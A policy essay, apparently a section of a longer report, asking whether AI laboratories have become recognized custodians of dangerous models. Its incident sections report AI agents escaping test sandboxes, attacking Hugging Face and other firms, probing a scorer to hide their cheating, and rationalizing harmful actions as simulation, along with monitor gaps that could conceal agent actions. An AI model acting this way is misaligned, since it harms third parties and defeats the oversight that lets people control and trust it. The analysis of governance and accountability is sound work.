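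Neutrality matters when several rival states have to accept the same custodian, so the first two conditions depend on it in the Red Cross case. Belligerents let the committee into their camps because it favours neither side, and ICANN's refusal to punish Russia helped protect its claim to serve everyone. The East India Company was not neutral, since it fought for its own interests and often for Britain's, but it needed recognition mainly from Britain. A company can therefore have a secure position at home without being neutral, but getting one abroad will be much harder.

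Harmlessness is the hardest requirement to assess, because ICANN isn't quite harmless. It could cause chaos by deleting a country's domain, although the server operators could refuse to publish the change. Their freedom to refuse partly makes up for ICANN's lack of the harmlessness that the Red Cross has. The East India Company had no such check on its army, and its critics in London could read about a war only after it had started.

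Srivastava told E-International Relations that people accept overlapping sovereign authority less readily now than they did in the chartered company's day, so a state would struggle to grant such a charter again. A licence like those that private reactor owners hold is more realistic. But under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the state accepts international safeguards on their reactors, and the owners have no standing with other governments. Neither the Red Cross nor ICANN is a precedent for giving such standing to a company that seeks profit, is tied to one country and holds something dangerous.

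## Whether AI laboratories have gained recognized standing

Acting as a custodian, claiming to be one and being accepted as one are separate things. The International Committee of the Red Cross helped prisoners of war for years before states gave it a place in a treaty. In 2026 two AI laboratories acted as custodians by withholding dangerous capabilities and choosing who could use them. The laboratories have been less consistent in how they describe their role, and governments have accepted less of it than the publicity suggests.

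### Who got the dangerous models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Within a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

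Anthropic gave the model to organizations that would use it to find and fix such flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other, unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay.

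The purpose was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. If it was right, its custody of this capability would last at most about a year.

Anthropic said in April that it was discussing the model with American officials, but it did not say that they had helped choose the partners. A few weeks later, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120, and the White House told it not to. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic denied that computing power was a constraint and said it was talking to the government about "bringing additional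 parties in".

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing, twice the number the White House had opposed adding. They came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others beforehand, but doesn't say whether officials approved the list. The government had no formal power over it until Lutnick's export order on 12 June.

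Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements and maintain software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Outsiders can understand this criterion and argue with it, which is a point in its favour. But Anthropic made the estimates itself, and it described no way for an organization it left out to appeal. In October it moved to a more regular system, in which security teams can apply for one of three levels of access.

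OpenAI made a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra on 1 September. It had already offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of an earlier model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI judged to have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for handling dangerous models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In expert tests, Astra escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

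OpenAI planned to release Astra generally with safeguards against such uses, but to give its advanced cyber functions at first only to a small group of testers. A spokesperson told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*) that the testers were people and organizations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. They included the US government, but OpenAI declined to name the others. Keeping the list secret may protect the testers from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether they fit that description.

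Both companies set the danger threshold, ran the tests and chose the recipients. This work is a large part of a custodian's job, and on the whole they seem to have done it responsibly. But a list of recipients drawn up in advance will miss some people who turn out to need the tool. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models for help, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

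### What the companies claim

OpenAI's 2018 charter makes the most ambitious claim, that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The charter concerns artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company promises to use any influence over how such systems are deployed for everyone's benefit. If another careful project comes close to building one first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and help it instead.

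OpenAI claims a fiduciary duty to humanity, which is a claim to stewardship because a fiduciary holds power on behalf of somebody else. Stewardship also requires answering to the people concerned, and humanity cannot take OpenAI to court. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California let OpenAI reorganize its business on several conditions, including that its directors consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. This is a partial substitute for accountability to humanity, since state officials can enforce such a condition but answer to voters in their own states.

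Anthropic relies on an internal body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trust has up to five members with no financial stake in Anthropic, who over time gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. This gives some control to people who do not profit from a risky release. The trustees choose their own successors, much as the Red Cross committee's members do. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent, so investors keep final control if they are nearly united.

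In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called for independent evaluators embedded in the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators whether or not other companies did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a laboratory could learn about dangerous internal tests long before a release. But a company that has invited them can ask them to leave, unless a contract or a law prevents it.

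In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for federal law published on 2 June 2026, OpenAI seems to give up any claim to the role of custodian. It argues that representative government, "not private companies acting alone", should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI. It accepts annual audits, whistleblower protection, penalties for breaking the rules and, eventually, a compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models before release.

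Under OpenAI's plan, however, the government's testing centre could only recommend changes, not approve or block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. The government would set the procedure, and the company would have to publish the findings and its response, which would make it embarrassing to ignore a serious warning. Amodei concedes considerably more by proposing that the government be able to block a dangerous release.

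OpenAI's argument for this limit is reasonable because the testing centre is new and small, and slow approvals could needlessly delay useful products. But the centre's present weakness justifies only a temporary limit, and OpenAI does not say in its plan when the limit would end.

In these documents the companies write mostly about their duties. They want to keep the privilege of deciding when to release a model, but they rarely present it as one.

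### What governments have accepted

Governments have asked AI companies for promises since at least July 2023, when President Biden brought seven companies to Washington. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

A larger group of sixteen companies made more specific promises in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and firms from France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set these levels themselves, with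 advice from their home governments where appropriate.

The commitments had mixed results. Several signatories had no framework ready by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and suffered no penalty. The summits also moved away from safety. According to MeriTalk, the declaration from the first summit in 2023 concentrated on safety, whereas the 2026 New Delhi declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures".

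The promise to publish a framework fared best where legislators made it law. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. These duties resemble a special responsibility in that they fall only on a few powerful companies, but the law gives those companies no matching privilege. It is written on the assumption that they have the models, but it does not endorse them as the right custodians.

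On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The Council's rules let it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, and it had invited AI companies before. In July 2023, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the Council that governments could not leave the development of AI to private companies alone.

Inviting two AI executives to give a briefing recognizes that they know something useful, but legislators also take evidence from oil companies without accepting them as guardians of the climate. The invitation gave the executives no vote, no duty to report back and no right to return, whereas the International Committee of the Red Cross has observer status at the UN General Assembly. The briefing shows that governments now think they need to hear from AI companies, which may lead to more formal roles later.

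The strongest candidate for recognition is the White House Accord of 29 September, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, which quotes most of the text, President Trump signed it with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, while Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

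1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and are also meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
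4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the company's teams and the auditors, and sees that the company acts on them.

The four layers make the company answer mainly to its own board. None of them requires it to tell the government about a failure or to publish an auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government also does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditors, and the companies will work out the standards together.

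The administration has since added some pressure. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that Trump's new task force had told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for forming the internal team and hiring an auditor, and the end of January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. It is too early to know whether they will meet these deadlines or how independent the auditors will be.

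The Accord has no legal force, but it could gain some indirectly. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for deceptive practices if it breaks its public promises. A listed company might also face legal action for misleading its investors. Customers could write the four layers into contracts, and courts could treat them as a measure of reasonable care, even for companies that never signed. According to the Accord itself, "it may make sense to codify these steps".

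| Event | Duty for the companies | New right for the companies | Who can enforce the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework and hold back models that are too dangerous | None | Nobody directly |
| Security Council briefing, 2026 | None | None | No duty to enforce |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Maintain four layers of oversight | None | Each company's board, and perhaps courts and regulators |
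| California's SB 53, in force since 2026 | Publish and follow a framework, and report critical incidents | None | The state's attorney general |

The Accord accepts, at least in words, that private companies hold the technology and have the main responsibility for it. The president signed its statement that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". But only the United States accepted this, and its officials had shown in June that they would take over the decision when they disagreed with a company's judgment. Four days before the signing, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's right to treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

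American officials have been more willing to recognize Anthropic's ability than its role as a custodian. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that in April even officials who disliked the company admitted it was building tools that could help national security. The government wanted the model, but this did not mean it accepted Anthropic as the right custodian. The laboratories therefore have considerable influence and a few special duties, but not yet recognized standing as custodians.

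### The case for accepting the role

The best argument for giving the laboratories this standing is that they know the models. Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was dangerous, withheld it from the public and told software makers about flaws, which the makers then repaired. The government's testing centre could hardly have done this. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) describes an office with no permanent head and $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The office had stopped publishing its research, and officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

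But a company that can build a model cannot necessarily guard it. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened. Public bodies make mistakes too. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and turned off key safeguards during tests in July. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including sending deceptive emails. On this evidence, neither companies nor public bodies can work safely without the other checking them.

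Companies are also faster than governments, at least at choosing who should get access. After the June export order, the Commerce Department took two weeks to approve a list of a little over 100 American organizations for Mythos. Anthropic had some partners working with Mythos Preview for several weeks before it announced the model. Governments can be faster at stopping things. Lutnick sent his order the day after he and other officials heard of the jailbreak. It might therefore be sensible for companies to propose who gets access and for officials to have a few days to object.

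There is also nobody else to do the job at present, because governments do not have the weights and the official testers depend on the companies. According to a report relayed by IANS, Washington will have to rely on the companies' assurances until it can assess advanced systems on its own. This strongly supports letting laboratories decide what happens to new models for now. It does little to justify making the arrangement permanent, because Congress could give the testing centre more money, as OpenAI itself has urged.

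### The case against it

The most obvious objection is that the laboratories profit from the decisions they would be trusted to make. A company that decides who may have a powerful defensive tool can use that decision to please its best customers. Amazon and Google, which were launch partners in Glasswing, are also Anthropic's investors and cloud hosts. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue.

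The companies can reply that holding a model back also costs them money. Both have also directed help to organizations that cannot pay much. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and in *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, OpenAI commits $1 billion in subsidized access, with priority for groups such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. These contributions are real, though they also introduce the products to possible customers. Private reactor owners also want profits, but they face inspectors they did not choose.

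Consent is a harder problem because the people whose safety depends on these choices did not agree to let Anthropic or OpenAI make them, and most live outside the United States. OpenAI's $1 billion programme starts with American defenders. Anthropic's estimate of how many people an attack would affect at least includes people abroad, and many of its partners maintain software used worldwide. Glasswing may therefore make a hospital in Kenya safer, but the hospital has no way to object if the next list leaves out the software it relies on.

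Supporters can fairly answer that nobody asked the hospital about nuclear weapons either, but that fault in the nuclear powers doesn't excuse it in a laboratory. The hospital's government also has no regular forum for questioning Anthropic, though it has one for questioning the nuclear powers.

The laboratories also appointed themselves, but this matters less than it may seem, because the founders of the Red Cross did the same. Their committee was harmless, however, while a laboratory with a model that can break into well-protected systems would need to submit to much stricter checks before other governments accepted it. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually be the best home for large security projects like Glasswing. If the suggestion was sincere, Anthropic regards its own role as provisional.

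Smaller developers complain instead that recognition for a few companies could shut out the rest. In August, the White House agreed on unpublished testing rules with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies, and a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present. The rules reportedly cover closed models but not those whose developers publish the weights. Smaller and open-source laboratories fear that customers will prefer models the government seems to have approved.

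The exclusion could help some smaller companies, because they escape a review of up to 30 days that their larger competitors face. It is still a poor way to make rules, because a laboratory cannot meet a standard it has not seen, and the large companies have an obvious interest in one that suits them. The Accord has a similar weakness, since six companies agreed on four layers of oversight and then said that "every company" training and deploying frontier models should adopt them. An outside auditor and a special board committee would cost Google little but might be expensive for a start-up. A start-up with a dangerous model does seem to need checking as much as Google does, but that is an argument for a public rule based on how dangerous a model is, which smaller companies could help to write.

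### A public licence for private governance

Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, has proposed a way to meet several of these objections. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that a single government regulator could keep up with the technology. He would have the government authorize and oversee several private bodies, which would set standards and certify developers. The scheme would work as follows:

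1. The legislature passes a law that allows the government to authorize private governing bodies.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies and submit to its oversight, or stay out of the system.
3. The body checks whether the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law normally demands.
4. If it does, the developer gets protection from tort claims, which are lawsuits for damages, when a customer misuses its model.

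Ball would apply the rules to companies rather than to individual models, because models change almost every week and a frontier model soon becomes ordinary. Oversight could then also cover models that a company uses only internally. He expects the frontier companies to be "the primary stewards" of machine intelligence, and his scheme would give that description some legal content by giving a certified laboratory a definite duty, a matching right and an overseer with public authority. None of the events of 2024 or 2026 gave a laboratory all three.

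If developers can choose who certifies them, certifiers have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid agencies to rate them, and many securities that received top ratings later failed. Ball expects this problem and includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. These would depend on officials who understand the technology well enough to notice a lax certifier, but he prefers private bodies partly because such officials are scarce. Even so, watching a few certifiers should be easier than watching every model.

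Ball's bargain would also shift some of the cost of accidents to victims. Suppose a criminal got round a certified model's safeguards and used it to attack a hospital. The hospital could still sue the criminal if he were found, but probably not the developer. Ball would say that the higher standard of care makes such attacks less likely, which is plausible but hard to measure. The developer's protection covers only misuse by customers, so it would not have applied to the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, where OpenAI was running the agent itself.

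A licence of this kind could settle a laboratory's position in the United States but not elsewhere. An Australian court would not have to respect an American promise of immunity, and the Australian government would have had no part in choosing the certifier. Countries could set the standard together, or recognize one another's certifiers as they already do for aircraft. A laboratory's standing would then depend on the consent of more than one government.

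## How an AI laboratory could lose its standing

Governments have not accepted the laboratories as custodians the way they accepted the Red Cross committee, so no laboratory has formal standing to lose. But officials mostly let these companies decide which models to train, how to test them and when to release them. A company could lose that freedom, and any chance of a more formal role, in four ways.

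| How the role ends | Who decides | Can the company get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails in its duties | Nobody formally; in practice governments, customers and victims | Yes, if outsiders can check that it has fixed the problem |
| It withdraws promises that the role rested on | The company | It can restore the promise at once, but not people's confidence in it |
| A public authority removes it | A regulator, legislature or court | Usually, by complying or by winning in court |
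| Others get the same capability | Rival developers, or anyone who publishes or steals the weights | Not for that capability, but a stronger model gives it a new lead |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs an online library where developers share AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking problems, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws and exchanged messages through an internal file service. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and later took over part of OpenAI's own research network.

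OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control, to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, they found about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents could already fake the answers to their problems. They were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would not catch them cheating. OpenAI says its own version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to avoid.

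Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, but that is a poor defence for a custodian. The first duty on the American military's 1948 list was to account for every weapon, and OpenAI could not account for its agents. In late May, staff had seen an agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

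Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

### Breaches during outside tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Meta said in August that one of its models had hacked another company. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May.

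Irregular, a company that tests models for the laboratories, had left internet access open by mistake, so the models in these cases did not have to break out of their test environments. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Reuters, 2026) contrasts the unknown flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited with the configuration errors behind the Meta and Anthropic breaches. In Gemini's test, the fictional target also had the same name as a real company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used login details from a public repository in the other two, but stopped after identifying the companies as real.

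Claude Mythos 5 behaved worse. It recognized that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.

A custodian that hands a dangerous model to a contractor has to make sure the contractor can contain it. Anthropic could reasonably put some of the blame on the tester, since the test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it largely accepts this duty in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company admits "a failure of operational security" and says it had relied on a single layer of defence. It also found that the models tended to reason towards convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic later added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

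### Pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Nolan (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic also suspended outside cyber tests of those models until testers agreed to stricter rules, such as checking before each test that the environment was sealed.

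OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that, before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they had used. In the same period it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

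Pauses cost money and may let a rival catch up, so they are better evidence of good faith than an apology. They are weaker evidence that the models are now under control, because each company chose what to stop and when to restart. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses at OpenAI, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

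### Whether candor preserves standing

Some people would let AI companies keep their role partly because the companies have been open. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an essay written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the July attack, Goldstein argues that AI companies may have to be the "gamekeepers" of the technology they make. He expects Washington to stay deadlocked for years and credits the leading companies with reporting honestly when their models deceive people or resist control. He wants them to agree on common tests and reporting rules, and to pay for an independent research body they cannot interfere with.

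Candor is part of a custodian's duty because people outside a laboratory cannot see its tests. Australia might never have learned of the Medicare breach if OpenAI had kept quiet. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. The large number of disclosures shows OpenAI's candor, but also how many incidents its agents had caused.

The disclosures were also less spontaneous than Goldstein's praise might suggest. Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI came forward. Anthropic deserves more credit, because it looked for breaches that nobody had accused it of, though it started two days after OpenAI's announcement. Irregular says it told the laboratories about the problem in late July. Google contacted the affected companies, but confirmed the breaches publicly only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. *Google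 Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) reports that Google had not thought the breaches warranted public disclosure.

Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic's answers about its three breaches were insufficient. Anthropic says the earliest happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Casar saw nothing to suggest that the company's systems would ever have caught it. He also complained that Anthropic had not released the logs, which would let outsiders test its claim that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the breaches. Publishing complete logs of a break-in might help other attackers, but Anthropic could show them to investigators privately.

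Casar's criticism is fair, but if companies that describe their failures in detail get hostile letters and subpoenas, while a company that says little escapes them for two months, the next laboratory may decide to say little. Regulators could counter this by reducing the penalty for companies that report promptly and increasing it for those that hide incidents. A reduced penalty would not mean that the company had met its duty.

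The American military has a better procedure for its own custodians. In August 2007 an Air Force crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. The Air Force withdrew the bomb wing's certification for nuclear work until it passed new inspections. An honest report and a pause in flying would not have been enough. Someone outside the wing decided when it was fit to resume, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic made that decision for themselves.

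### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and set safety measures for each. The company promised that if it could build stronger models before it could apply the measures they required, it would pause training or delay release until the measures were ready.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy relies on published goals and on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its own defences and the dangers of its models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets out the goals, which cover security, safeguards against misuse, model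 behaviour, and government policy. These goals are weaker than a promise to stop, because the company can miss them and carry on.

Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful company paused, less careful ones might set the pace of development. In 2023 it had hoped its policy would encourage similar rules elsewhere, but the US federal government had passed no binding ones. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic was not alone in making it. In 2025 OpenAI had reserved the right to relax some of its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

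Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, told TIME it showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models' abilities. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. The exception for close competition is also a problem because it lifts the policy's constraints when rivals are close, which is when a company finds it hardest to pause and is most tempted to cut corners.

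Events since then give some support to both sides. Anthropic paused some training in the summer without having promised to, so it still showed restraint after dropping the promise. But nobody could have relied on that pause in advance. When Casar asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable training until METR had finished its review, the company had no rule that settled the question.

The Risk Reports have already proved useful. The one from August 2026, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on, disclosed that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April. Anthropic had promised safeguards under its old policy but failed to run this one for contractors. It promised less about stopping under the new policy, but it told the public about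 the failure. A good custodian would run the safeguards it promised and also disclose its failures.

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise on its own, though law and earlier agreements make this a little harder. California's SB 53 lets a developer change its safety framework but requires it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's promise at Seoul in 2024 to hold back models that are too dangerous had no exception for a close race, and in July 2026 the company was still reporting on how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. It is hard to see how Anthropic could fully keep the Seoul promise while using the exception in version 3.0.

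Anthropic could restore its 2023 promise to pause, but people would now know that it might drop the promise again under pressure. The company says it wants a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. If that existed, a promise to pause would be more credible than the 2023 one, because Anthropic could not cancel it alone.

### Removal by law

The European Commission has the most direct powers to restrict a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. If necessary, it can require the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent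 of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can first hold a formal dialogue with the company and make binding any remedies the company offers. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. Anthropic had asked for a process more like this when it received Lutnick's export letter in June. A company that lost access to the European market could return after fixing the problem.

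But the Commission can only bar a model from the European market. The company would keep the weights and could go on using the model elsewhere. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, so the Commission would have a weaker case for acting against the unreleased research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission might still ask what the attack revealed about how carefully the company handles the models it sells in Europe.

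The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must rely on an older, broader law that lets it sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) confirmed. Each is more than 50 pages long and asks for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A month earlier, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks.

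The request for marketing material may matter most. The victims of the summer's breaches were mainly businesses, so it could be hard to show that consumers were injured. It would be easier to accuse a company of deception if it advertised its models as safe while knowing of serious failures. Several state attorneys general have also taken up consumer protection. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and in October a group of states sued the company under their consumer laws.

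An FTC case can lead to a company losing its models as well as money. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models built with customers' photos, because it had misled them about how it used the pictures. An order to destroy a frontier model would take away the model itself, which the European powers do not, but it would be a far bigger step than the Everalbum order, and a court might well refuse to support it. Ferguson also belongs to the White House's AI task force, which Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. That could make the agency reluctant to use its strongest remedies.

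The Illinois audit law works more slowly, by having outsiders examine what a frontier developer does. An audit can show that a company is unfit to hold a dangerous model, but a state official, a customer or an insurer still has to act on the findings. The law's advantage over the audits in the White House Accord is that the company cannot drop the duty when it becomes inconvenient. An audit could have revealed, well before July, that OpenAI was not monitoring its riskiest tests.

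Each of these authorities can therefore take away a different part of the role, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Anthropic from its systems. A legislature could go further and make it a crime to hold a frontier model without a licence. No authority has that kind of power over a nuclear-armed state. The UN Security Council can impose binding measures, but five of the nine nuclear powers can veto them. It has sanctioned North Korea since 2006 without getting it to disarm. In 1991 the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear programme, but Iraq had just lost a war and had not yet built a bomb. South Africa, which had built bombs, dismantled them voluntarily.

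A government that depends on a company may hesitate to use its powers against that company, as Parliament did for decades with the East India Company. A regulator might find it much easier to punish a laboratory whose models the government could replace.

### When everyone has the model

A laboratory can also lose its role because others catch up, even if it keeps its promises and obeys every regulator. OpenAI expects that many other models, including open ones, will soon match the abilities used in the Hugging Face attack.

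Estimates of how long a laboratory's lead would last vary. Epoch AI, a research organization, calculated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. It had estimated a gap of about a year in 2024, using a different method. Anthropic had expected other companies to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, though not necessarily with open models. Epoch's 2025 figure measures general ability, and open models could be much further behind at finding new software flaws. A laboratory will probably have a dangerous capability to itself for between a few months and a year.

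If open models are only three months behind, a two-week pause uses up about a sixth of the lead. Anthropic's reason for version 3.0 is strongest when the lead is this short, because a long pause by one company might end with the same capability publicly available with fewer safeguards. But a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair software, as the Glasswing partners were supposed to do.

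Once anyone can download an equivalent model, a laboratory's control over its own copy prevents little misuse. Even if it guards that copy perfectly and refuses every suspicious customer, those customers can use the free model. Its classifiers protect people only from attackers who are unwilling or unable to run their own model. They still protect many people, because large models need expensive computers, but that number falls as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models improve.

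The United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb in 1949 but remained the custodian of its own warheads. Guarding them mattered as much as before, because a thief still could not easily get a bomb elsewhere. Once a model's weights are published, a thief has no need to steal the laboratory's copy, and nobody can recall the other copies.

The laboratory can become a custodian again by building a stronger model, which gives it another lead of uncertain length. Any formal role would have to follow this cycle. Officials could relax the limits on who may use a model once equivalent models are public, and apply those limits to the company's next model before it is finished. They should keep the containment rules in place when they relax access, because a thousand agents running on a laboratory's own computers can attack a hospital or a rival company even if their model is free to download.
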